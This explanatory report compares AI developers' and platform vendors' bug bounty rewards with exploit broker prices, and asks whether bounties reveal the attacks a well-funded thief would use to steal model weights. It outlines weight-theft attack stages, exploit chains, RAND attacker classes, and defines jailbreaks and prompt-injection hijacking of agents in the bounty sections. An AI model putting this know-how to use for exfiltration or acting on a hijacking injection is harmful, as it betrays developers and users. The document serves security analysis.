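# Bug bounty payouts and exploit broker prices: do bounties cover the attacks that threaten AI model weights?

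## What are bounties, exploit brokers and attacker coverage?

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems under published rules, so that it can fix them. An exploit broker also pays outsiders for flaws, but it wants a working attack that stays secret, which it resells, mostly to governments and their contractors. Brokers often offer far more than bounty programs do for what sounds like the same bug.

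AI developers also run bounties, and one of the assets they most need to protect is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Companies keep most of their defences private, so outsiders have little evidence of whether a developer could keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service. The size of a bounty is one of the few things they can see. Large rewards are only partial evidence that a developer has already found the bugs a well-funded thief would use, because several conditions must all hold for that to be true, and price is evidence for only some of them.

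### From a defect to access

Suppose a browser mishandles a malformed image and writes past the end of a block of memory. So far this is only a defect. Then a person or a language model suspects that it matters for security and writes it up. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calls this write-up a candidate report, and uses "accepted vulnerability" only for a finding that the software's maintainers have confirmed. A proof of concept is evidence that the flaw matters, such as an image file that crashes the browser or shows that an outsider can control what the browser writes to memory. It may still work only one time in five, and only on the researcher's own machine.

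A reliable exploit uses that control to run the attacker's code nearly every time, on the versions that targets use. The former broker Shwartz (2019), in *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, based his price estimates on exploits that work about 95 percent of the time and finish in about three seconds. Even a reliable exploit is rarely enough on its own. Modern browsers run code in a sandbox, a process with very few rights, so the attacker needs a second flaw to get out, perhaps a third to gain full control of the machine, and another to survive a restart. A series of exploits that together take an attacker from outside a system to the control they want is called an exploit chain.

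Controlling one laptop is only the first step in stealing model weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of a study of weight theft at RAND, a US research organisation, described the steps of an attack in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A message or web page runs code on an employee's computer. The attacker then moves from that computer to the company's servers, reaches the weights, copies them and sends them out. Encryption, dedicated hardware and intrusion monitoring may block the attacker, who may need another vulnerability to get past each one.

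Later products cost much more because most material drops out between stages. Pesoli and colleagues put the cost of one validated finding at (G + V) / (N × s), where G is the cost of generating N candidate reports, V is the cost of checking them, and s is the share that are genuine. Proving impact adds a cost, I, and only a share e of the genuine flaws are exploitable, so one exploitable finding costs (G + V + I) / (N × s × e). With made-up figures of 1,000 candidates, a tenth of them genuine and a tenth of those exploitable, the work yields 100 validated findings but only ten exploitable ones. Each exploitable finding costs at least ten times as much as a validated one and is not yet a reliable exploit.

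AI is changing these costs, most clearly at the early stages. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's count of 271 bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model found for a single Firefox release, 180 of them high-severity. Anthropic has also demonstrated Mythos developing exploits on its own, so AI can contribute to the later stages too. Pesoli and colleagues nonetheless argue that the price of a production exploit chain does not simply fall to the cost of running a model, because buyers also pay for scarcity, secrecy and timing.

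Who knows about a flaw matters as much as how far somebody has developed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is publicly known and usually has a patch, which some users have not installed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* also counts as n-days flaws that the maker knows about but has not yet patched. Reporting a zero-day to a bounty program starts the process of turning it into an n-day, which a broker's customer pays to prevent.

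Bounty programs and brokers mostly buy at different stages of an exploit's development. Bounty programs pay for disclosure plus enough evidence for the maker to act, which usually means an accepted vulnerability with a proof of concept (some pay extra for a working exploit). Brokers pay for reliable exploits and chains, and they pay most for those that work remotely, need no action by the victim and escape detection. Brokers also deal in components of a chain, and Shwartz lists information leaks and ways around a system's built-in protections as saleable ones. Wordfence, a security company that runs a bounty for WordPress software, pays nothing for a flaw that needs another flaw to exploit, unless the affected software or WordPress itself already contains the other one. A researcher with one good component may therefore be able to sell it to a broker even if a program with rules like these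 would not pay for it.

### How a bounty report proceeds

The hunter finds a bug within the program's scope, writes down how to reproduce it and submits the report. Staff then triage the report by reproducing the bug, checking for duplicates and rating its severity. At Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, either the platform's own triage team or the program's owner confirms the bug, and a hunter who has waited more than two weeks can formally request a response. Bugcrowd gives low priority to bugs that affect single users, require interaction or need significant prerequisites. This policy suits a company protecting millions of customers better than one facing a targeted theft, where the attacker may need only one administrator's laptop and has months to arrange the prerequisites.

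Payment, patch and publication follow in varying order. Wordfence's terms allow it to publish a flaw once it has accepted the report and a patch exists. It may also publish if it has not accepted the report within 14 days or if the software's developer does not respond. On payment, the hunter grants Wordfence an exclusive and perpetual licence, so exclusive rights are not limited to the secret market.

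Middlemen who buy bugs differ in whom they tell. The Zero Day Initiative, which the security company Trend Micro funds, buys bugs in other firms' products. It pays less than other buyers, uses the information to improve Trend Micro's defences and always tells the manufacturer, according to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018). The article contrasts this "white" market with a "grey" one of companies, brokers and governments, in which the buyer shares the bug only with paying clients.

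### How a broker sale proceeds

A broker has to assess an exploit that loses its value if the seller reveals too much and the sale then falls through. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program* (2010) describes how one US broker handled this in 13 steps. The researcher signed a non-disclosure agreement, proved their identity and filled in a form describing the exploit. Netragard and its buyer set a price from the form alone, which the researcher could refuse. The researcher handed over the code only after accepting the price. Netragard then tested the code, and if it failed, the researcher had a chance to repair it. Once the researcher signed the purchase agreement, they gave up all rights to the exploit and could no longer withdraw. Netragard paid in three equal instalments over three months and bought exploits only on an exclusive basis.

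The process Shwartz described nine years later is similar, but the contract is stricter. The specification covers the bug type, result, supported versions, reliability and running time, and the researcher guarantees that result on an agreed configuration to within about 5 percent. The buyer then has 14 days to test the exploit, or 21 if questions arise, and can decline it if it does not meet the specification. Buyers pay nothing in advance. They usually pay sums below $100,000 in full once the exploit passes, while for larger sums the two sides split the risk. An exclusive sale transfers ownership, while a non-exclusive sale grants a licence that the researcher can sell several times. Shwartz's firm charged clients a fee on top of the price, 15 percent for governments and 17 percent for companies.

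The seller's work often continues after the sale. A researcher may have to adapt the exploit to new versions, or supply a different one if the maker patches the flaw. Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers* describes the broker Crowdfense's process as submission, technical evaluation, contract and pricing, then maintenance over time. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, stole exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. His contracts provided for an initial payment and then periodic payments for support. They were worth up to $4 million, according to the US Department of Justice, and Williams received $1.3 million. An advertised maximum, or list price, may differ even more from the realised price, the sum somebody actually paid.

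Exploit buyers and sellers have little trust in each other. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a seller may have sold an "exclusive" exploit twice, which raises the chance that somebody discovers it early. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen told the Lawfare podcast that sellers who don't know any government customers go through a middleman, who may sell to another middleman. Each middleman adds a markup, and the original seller may never learn who ends up using the exploit.

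### Who would steal model weights

A model's weights hold the results of the most expensive parts of AI development in a file that somebody can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating text with such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals. A state could gain years of progress in a strategic competition. Nevo worries more about abuse, because a stolen model that can help somebody do something terrible remains dangerous after its developer has released a better one.

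But "a state" covers a wide range of attackers, so RAND sorts operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions below from the 2024 study. The last column shows the chance, as scored by experts in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, that one operation succeeds in finding and using an individual zero-day against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away.

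| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Chance of success with a zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 20–40% |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 60–80% |
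| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Over 80% |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Over 80% |

According to Nevo, OC4 operations are the most advanced that most countries can run, while the most capable countries can run more than 100 of them a year. The experts were less sure about these attackers than about criminals. They disagreed especially over who has direct access to zero-days in bulk. Their averaged scores for this were 20–40 percent for OC3, 60–80 percent for OC4 and over 80 percent for OC5.

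Exploit prices are a poor guide to what the strongest attackers can do. RAND cautions against treating the price of a browser exploit as the cost of an attack, because states build capabilities once and use them many times. States can also obtain zero-days without buying them. According to Nevo, Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with a presence in China to report vulnerabilities to the government, which passes them to its offensive units. A capable attacker can also break into the channels other people use to report flaws, such as a bounty program's inbox. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* notes that many other states do buy on the open market, partly because they lack in-house capacity. Broker prices are probably a better guide to those states than to an OC5 operation.

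RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. The claims are weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Developers use the scale in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a policy in which the developer promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". Taken at face value, that means protection against one professional with $10,000, but the paper objects that the phrase is vague and that RAND puts no probability on "likely".

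### Attacker coverage and the four premises

Attacker coverage is the share of the attacks available to a given adversary that a testing method would find and report before the adversary uses them. It has no single value for a bounty program. The same program might cover much of what an OC2 attacker can do and very little of what an OC5 attacker can. To infer high coverage of a well-funded thief from a well-paid bounty, one has to accept four premises:

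1. The flaws that matter for stealing the weights are in the bounty's scope.
2. People able to find those flaws look for them.
3. Those people report what they find rather than sell it.
4. What they find overlaps with what the attacker holds.

Shortfalls in the four premises multiply. If, purely for illustration, each premise held for 80 percent of the attacks that had passed the ones before it, coverage would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. This slightly understates what bounties achieve, since one reported link can break a whole chain until the attacker finds a replacement. But a bounty that covered 90 of an attacker's 100 attacks would still leave ten, and a thief needs only one. Pesoli and colleagues also point out that attackers readily switch to known flaws, stolen credentials, insiders or suppliers when these are cheaper than a new exploit.

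The size of a reward affects whether capable people look for bugs and whether they report them. A larger reward may attract researchers who would otherwise ignore the program. Shwartz, a former exploit broker speaking in 2019, thought most bounty hunters went after easy bugs for quick money, and noted that 70 percent of the vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne, a large bounty platform, concerned the web. His view is dated and comes from the broker's side of the market. A larger reward also narrows the gap between what a bounty pays and what a buyer would pay, so finders are less tempted to sell. Money is not their only concern, however. Selling abroad can require an export licence, while reporting to the maker does not, and Shwartz closed his brokerage after somebody threatened him in a café.

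The program's rules determine what is in scope, and some of the 38 routes to the weights on RAND's list, such as bribery and wiretaps, are not software flaws. The overlap between the flaws that bounty hunters find and those that attackers find depends on how many flaws the software contains and where each side searches. Higher rewards may increase this overlap by attracting more hunters, but a developer that doubled every reward might still not learn of the one zero-day that an intelligence agency is keeping to use against the developer's servers.

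## How much do bounty programs pay?

Most bounty payments are small and far below the advertised maximums. OpenAI offers up to $100,000 for a single flaw before bonuses, but its average payment in early 2026 was about $591. Apple offers up to $2 million and has paid an average of roughly $44,000 per rewarded researcher since 2020. A company's maximum still shows which attack it most wants reported, and researchers occasionally earn that amount.

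These averages do not all measure the same thing. Bugcrowd's figure for OpenAI is a mean per rewarded bug, so it excludes reports that earned nothing. Apple and Google publish their total payments and the number of researchers they paid, which gives a mean per person, and one person may have reported many bugs. A few very large rewards can raise all of these means, so the medians are probably lower.

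### AI developers

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with rewards from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one, according to Techopedia. In July 2024, OpenAI's program page listed the usual range as $200 to $6,500. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

The average payment rose only 17 percent while the maximum rose fivefold. When the maximum was still $20,000, Techopedia reported 112 rewarded vulnerabilities and an average payment of $503.76. About a year after the maximum rose, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported a total of 417 rewarded bugs and an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months.

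The later average also makes it very unlikely that OpenAI paid anybody $100,000 in those three months. With one such payout, the program would have had to reward at least 256 bugs that quarter to average $590.95, even if every other bug earned only the $200 minimum. That is more than 60 percent of all the bugs it had rewarded in nearly three years. OpenAI may have paid the maximum at some other time.

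In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical findings. The midpoints of those ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now earns up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report and adds a loyalty bonus that grows with the researcher's tier. The average payment should therefore now be higher than $591. It may not have quadrupled, because the reported increase applies to medium findings and above, and the low average suggests that many of the rewarded bugs were minor.

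Anthropic runs its security program on HackerOne. The news site Gigazine reported a maximum payout of $10,000. The only sum in Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 is $100, which the company may pay for a report that leads it to document a risk, or for reporting a flaw that a third party fixes. The policy also separates core from non-core assets, and findings in non-core assets presumably earn less. A product in beta or research preview counts as non-core for its first month.

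Google has a separate bounty program for its AI products. The top reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. It covers what Google calls "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI feature change a victim's account or data, in flagship products such as Gemini and the AI features in Search. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $15,000 for the same kind of attack on standard products, which include the developer tool AI Studio.

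The program also lists model theft, at up to $5,000, in the same reward band as flaws that help phishers. That is very little compared with the cost of training a model. A researcher who reached a model by taking over Google's servers could presumably report the flaw to Google's cloud program instead, where the maximum is 50 times higher. The reward depends on the route as well as on what the attacker could take, so the model theft listing alone could understate what Google pays.

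Google has typically paid somewhat more for AI flaws than OpenAI did, at least to selected hunters. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only hacking event on AI products in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. According to Expert Insights, Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for AI flaws when its dedicated program opened later that year. If the two figures count the same rewards, nearly all the money came from the Tokyo event.

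### Rewards for jailbreaks and misuse

AI developers also use the name "bug bounty" for programs that pay for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce material it should refuse. A jailbreak changes what the model answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. These rewards are therefore almost no evidence about weight security, and adding them to a developer's security rewards would overstate its spending on protecting weights.

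In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000. To earn the full reward, a jailbreak must defeat the whole of a challenge that OpenAI sets in advance, though OpenAI may pay less for partial success. Hunters must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports an offer of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the filters that stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is two and a half times the reported maximum for a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a standing program that also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and that sends reports of ordinary technical flaws to a different address.

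OpenAI launched a third program, for misuse, in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak information or do harm. The hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. The program pays up to $7,500, and Quinn reported that the first two rewards averaged $500.

OpenAI's security and misuse programs overlap somewhat. The misuse program also accepts flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, and staff may move a report from one program to the other. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, academic research on the disclosure of model weights went to an email address outside the bounty, and the company said it might reward such work "in some very limited cases".

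### Clouds, hypervisors and browsers

Model weights are stored on servers that run much software the AI developer did not write, and employees access those servers through browsers and phones that other companies make. A thief could exploit a flaw in any of these products, so their makers' bounties are as relevant as the AI developer's own, and often larger.

In November 2026 Google Cloud introduced a top reward of $250,000, called Root-in-Cloud. *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty to USD $250,000* (Sugue, 2026) describes the target as full administrative control over any customer's organisation or project, starting with no access. Such an attack could expose the weights of an AI developer that stored them with a cloud provider. According to SecurityWeek, an earlier version of the program paid up to $50,000 for a flaw that let one customer read another's data, and 1.5 times the normal reward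 for a report of exceptional quality.

Google Cloud has made some large payments. One researcher received $148,337 for ways to run code on Google Cloud's production systems, according to VPN Central's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability*. That sum covered more than one report and included $75,000 for a single exploit chain that gave deeper access. At a June 2025 event on cloud products, Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. Payments averaged about $4,900 per report at a Las Vegas event later that year and about $5,300 at one in Mexico City. All three events were invitation-only, so ordinary submissions probably earn less.

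Cloud providers often run several customers' virtual machines on one physical server and rely on a program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. An attacker who rents one virtual machine and breaks through the hypervisor may be able to read whatever else is on that server. Google runs a contest, kvmCTF, for attacks on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system on most servers. At the launch, SecurityWeek listed these rewards:

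| Result against KVM | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any memory address | $100,000 |
| Reading any memory address, or writing to a limited range | $50,000 |
| Crashing the system | up to $20,000 |
| Reading a limited range | up to $10,000 |

A researcher who can read a limited range of memory earns 4% of the payout for a full escape, although an attacker could use that ability as one step in an exploit chain.

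Other kernel flaws can be harder to sell to Google. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in 2026 Google's Android program narrowed its focus in the Linux kernel to the parts that Google maintains. It makes an exception if the researcher has concrete proof that a flaw is exploitable on Android or Google's own devices, which a flaw that matters only on servers would not meet. The same program pays $1.5 million for its most valuable attack, which takes over the Titan M security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the user and survives a restart. It pays half as much if the attack does not survive a restart.

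Rewards for Chrome, Google's browser, changed twice in 2026. Google first cut the base reward for a memory error to $500, and SecurityWeek cited researchers who said that some rewards had become ten times smaller. In October Google raised the base to $2,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the new rewards. In Chrome's more privileged processes, Google pays $4,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker read memory in a controlled way and up to $20,000 for one that allows controlled writes. In the renderer, the sandboxed process that displays web pages, it pays up to $8,000 for writes.

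Throughout these changes, Google offered up to $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit chain, and another $250,000 for defeating MiraclePtr, one of the browser's protections against memory errors. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reported that Google paid $250,000 in October 2026 to the security company XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build such a chain in six days. The payment was 125 times the base reward for a memory error.

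Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its bounty programs in 2025, an average of roughly $24,000 each. In 2024 it paid nearly $12 million to 660 researchers, an average of about $18,000. These averages are per person, and some researchers collected several rewards in a year.

### Apple's program

Apple has the highest published rewards of the programs described here. In late 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million, for a zero-click chain of exploits, which takes over a device remotely without the user doing anything. Apple designed the reward around mercenary spyware, the phone-hacking tools that companies sell to governments, and said it was the largest offered by any bounty program it knew of.

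Apple's current bounties rise steeply as an attack gets deeper into a device. A researcher who can run code inside the sandbox of Apple's Safari browser can earn $10,000. Escaping the sandbox raises the maximum to $300,000, and going on to control the kernel raises it to $1 million. A zero-click remote attack that begins with a phone number or email address earns up to $350,000 if it stops short of the kernel and up to $2 million if it reaches it. If the user has to do something first, such as tap a link, the maximum for reaching the kernel falls to $1 million.

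Apple advertises payouts of more than $5 million, a figure that includes bonuses. The company adds 50 percent for a flaw unique to new code in a beta release, and 100 percent for one that defeats the specific protections of Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who expect targeted attacks. A chain that earned both bonuses would add $3 million to a $2 million reward, for a total of $5 million. Apple may also add a discretionary bonus for exceptional research, which is presumably how a payment could exceed $5 million.

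Apple also prices attacks on Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which it runs AI requests too large for a phone. These rewards are the closest on its list to an attack on an AI developer's servers:

| Result against Private Cloud Compute | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs the attacker's own code with any privileges | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that exposes a user's requests | $250,000 |
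| Exposure of a user's requests from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Running unapproved code from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a configuration error | $50,000 |

Apple's top reward is ten times OpenAI's base maximum. However, Apple set these rewards to protect users' requests and lists no separate reward for copying the model.

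Actual payments are far below these maximums. Between 2020 and late 2025, Apple paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, or roughly $44,000 each, which is about 2% of the current top reward. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the top reward was $1 million or less until November 2025. Several individual reports earned $500,000. Apple now also pays $1,000 for low-impact reports outside its categories, and it says many of these are newcomers' first reports.

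### Why programs rarely pay the maximum

A program's maximum payout usually comes with conditions that rule out many real attacks. To earn Google Cloud's $250,000, a researcher must not use stolen or leaked credentials, trick a user or start from an existing foothold in the victim's project. They must also prove the access cryptographically on an account Google has set aside. Apple pays its top rewards only for attacks on the latest hardware and software, though an attack on last year's phone might be just as useful to a spy whose target still carries one. Researchers must also demonstrate the attack through markers Apple builds into its systems for this purpose.

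Hunters also have to stop early. According to Sugue, a researcher who manages to run code on Borg, the system behind Google's production services, must stop at once and may not extract credentials or move to other machines. Anthropic forbids researchers to exploit a flaw further than is necessary to prove it exists. A responsible company can hardly do without these rules, because they protect customers. But the hunter often cannot show how far an attack would have gone, so the company has to estimate the impact when it sets the reward. Google says only that it will review reports of code running on Borg to decide whether they qualify for the $250,000.

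Companies keep much discretion over the amount. OpenAI's 2024 rules let it change a finding's priority and reward at its "sole discretion", though it promised a detailed explanation to anyone whose finding it downgraded. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A hunter who spends months on a serious flaw may earn nothing if someone else reported it a week earlier. Averages per rewarded bug exclude such cases and incorrect reports. Sugue quotes Google Cloud's program lead saying that the number of valid reports had been stable for 18 months while the total number of reports had "grown tremendously". The average payment per submission may well have fallen, even where the average reward did not.

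Sometimes nobody submits a qualifying attack. When Apple set a reward of $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on downloaded software, it had never received one that worked without the user's help. Nobody had demonstrated broad unauthorised access to iCloud either, and Apple now offers $1 million for that. An unclaimed reward does not show whether the attack is extremely hard, whether capable people did not try, or whether they succeeded and sold the result elsewhere.

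XBOW's payment suggests that AI could make maximum rewards more common, since six days is very little time for a full browser chain. But this is only one case, and Google has already shown that it will cut rewards when AI makes a class of bug easier to find.

The table compares maximum and typical payments. If a program has no published average for the target, the last column shows the nearest available figure, with a label.

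| Target | Maximum | Typical payment or nearest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $100,000; $172,000 with bonuses | $591 mean per rewarded bug, before the November 2026 rise |
| Anthropic, security | $10,000 (reported) | $100 for a report that leads to a documented risk (list price) |
| Google AI products | $20,000; $30,000 with bonuses | About $5,700 mean per report at an invitation-only event |
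| Google Cloud | $250,000 | About $12,300 mean per report at an invitation-only event |
| KVM hypervisor | $250,000 (at launch) | Up to $10,000 for the lowest tier (list price) |
| Chrome | $250,000 for a full chain, plus $250,000 for defeating MiraclePtr | $2,000 base reward for a memory error (list price) |
| Android and Pixel | $1.5 million | About $24,000 mean per researcher in 2025, across all Google programs |
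| Apple devices | $2 million; over $5 million with bonuses | About $44,000 mean per researcher, 2020 to 2025, across Apple's program |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | $1 million | $50,000 for the lowest tier (list price) |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | $50,000 | Smaller discretionary sums for partial success |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | No typical figure published with the offer |
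| OpenAI, misuse | $7,500 | $500 mean for the first two rewards |

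## How much do brokers and governments pay for exploits?

Brokers advertise up to $9 million for the most valuable phone attacks, and two buyers have advertised $20 million, but most of the individual exploits with a known price sold for between $39,000 and $900,000. The one known contract for $2 million was never paid in full. A capable state may spend less than these prices on each attack, because it can develop its own exploits and reuse each one many times.

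### Advertised prices

In 2007 no buyer published a price list, so sellers had to guess what to charge. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) gathered the few public estimates and concluded that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw could be anything from $5,000 to $250,000. Miller, a security researcher, had recently tried to sell two exploits.

Zerodium, a broker founded by Chaouki Bekrar of the French exploit company Vupen, published a price list in late 2015. According to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*, the top price was $500,000 for an iPhone exploit, five times the price for Android. Zerodium had just run a six-week promotion offering $1 million for an iPhone exploit, and announced that one team had won. Fortune (2016) reported that a rival broker, Exodus Intelligence, also offered $500,000.

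Most of the later history comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled from press reports, leaks and court papers. It names a source for each figure, but it gives the wrong date for Peter Williams's sentencing, so its other details need some caution. It reports that Zerodium raised its top iPhone price to $1.5 million in 2016 and $2 million in January 2019. Later in 2019 Zerodium offered $2.5 million for Android, the first time an advertised Android price exceeded the iPhone price.

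Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, set much higher prices in 2024. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reports a total budget of $30 million, with the individual prices shown in the last column below. The compilation also lists an offer of up to $9 million for an exploit chain that takes over a phone through a text message without any action by the user.

| Target | Zerodium, late 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
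|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $100,000 | $2.5 million | up to $5 million |
| Chrome | $80,000 | $500,000 | up to $3 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | No entry until 2017 | $1.5 million | $3–5 million |

The maximum price for a Chrome exploit rose more than 37-fold in under nine years, though the rows are not perfectly comparable because brokers changed their specifications over the years. The compilation cites a 2022 study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, which found that brokers' advertised maximums rose about 44 percent a year.

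Prices rose mainly because phones and browsers became harder to attack. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026), drawing on a 2019 talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, reports that taking full control of an iPhone took about five components in 2015 and roughly ten by 2019. The seller also has to keep every component working as Apple releases updates. Prices can also fall. Zerodium cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need one tap by the user from $1.5 million to $1 million, citing an oversupply.

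The highest advertised prices come from buyers with little public record of paying them. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government, offered at most $200,000 until early 2023. That September it announced it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for an exploit chain against the messaging app Telegram. By August 2025, according to the compilation, it had cut its price for a phone chain to $2.5 million. The US Treasury has since sanctioned it. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that a startup in the Gulf was offering $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone.

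### Prices for servers, hypervisors and VPNs

Brokers pay the most for phone exploits, but most of the systems between an attacker and model weights are servers. Brokers have focused less on servers and pay much less for exploits against them. On its 2015 price list, Zerodium offered up to $50,000 for an escape from a virtual machine, a tenth of its iPhone price. It offered up to $40,000 for exploits against mail servers such as Microsoft Exchange and Postfix, or against OpenSSL, the library that many servers use for encryption.

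Hypervisor prices had risen tenfold by 2019. Early that year Zerodium doubled its price for an escape from ESXi, VMware's hypervisor, to $200,000. SecurityWeek reported that in March it raised the offer to $500,000 and extended it to Microsoft's Hyper-V, which it had not bought before. The exploit had to work reliably on a default configuration and give the attacker full access to the host machine. Bekrar said that Zerodium's government customers needed such exploits and that he believed ESXi had many undiscovered critical flaws. The $500,000 offer may have been a temporary promotion.

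A company that runs many ESXi machines usually manages them through another VMware product, vCenter Server, so whoever controls vCenter can control every virtual machine it manages. Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for an exploit that took over vCenter over the network without a password or any action by a user, according to Security Affairs' *Exploit broker Zerodium is looking for VMware vCenter Server exploits*. Its 2019 iPhone price was twenty times that. For somebody who wants to steal a large file from a company's servers, the vCenter exploit could easily be worth more than the iPhone chain.

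Most of the brokers' customers are police forces and intelligence agencies that want to read people's phones, and prices reflect that demand. The price of an exploit is therefore a poor measure of how much it would help someone steal model weights. Crowdfense's 2024 expansion included enterprise software, however, so demand may be shifting.

The compilation's only price for an exploit against a VPN, the software employees use to connect to a company's network, comes from a criminal forum. In 2024 an anonymous seller asked about $30,000 in bitcoin for an exploit against Fortinet's VPN, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. Nothing shows that the exploit worked or that anyone bought it.

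Low prices have not kept attackers away from business systems. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's figure that 48 percent of them, or about 43, were in enterprise products. These counts include only detected zero-days.

### Documented sales

The best evidence of exploit prices comes from the case against Williams, because US investigators obtained his contracts. Williams worked for Trenchant, which sells exploits to the US and its closest intelligence allies and is owned by the US defence contractor L3Harris. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he began stealing from Trenchant's secure network in April 2022 and took at least eight exploit components.

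Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, a newsletter article based on court papers, gives the prices of three of the eight exploits. Operation Zero agreed to pay $240,000 for the first, with more to follow once it had confirmed that the exploit worked. In late 2023 it agreed to pay $2 million for the second. In June 2025 it agreed to pay $500,000 for the last, with $300,000 due that month and $100,000 in each of two later instalments. If all eight contracts came to $4 million, the other five averaged about $250,000 each.

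Williams received roughly a third of the total, partly because some of the rest depended on support he had yet to provide. He was still waiting for payment for the last component when FBI agents confronted him in August 2025.

Court papers do not identify the products that the eight components attacked. They do show that Williams discovered a broker in South Korea reselling some of the code he had sold to Operation Zero. The final users may therefore have paid more in total than he was promised.

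Leaked documents are nearly as good as court records as evidence of exploit prices. In 2015 somebody published 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments and bought exploits to install it. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used the leaked emails to reconstruct its purchases, and the compilation reproduces his figures. Hacking Team bought three exploits for Adobe's Flash Player from one Russian researcher, on non-exclusive terms, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. It paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an exploit for Adobe Reader, and $95,000 for one that gives an attacker higher privileges on a Windows computer.

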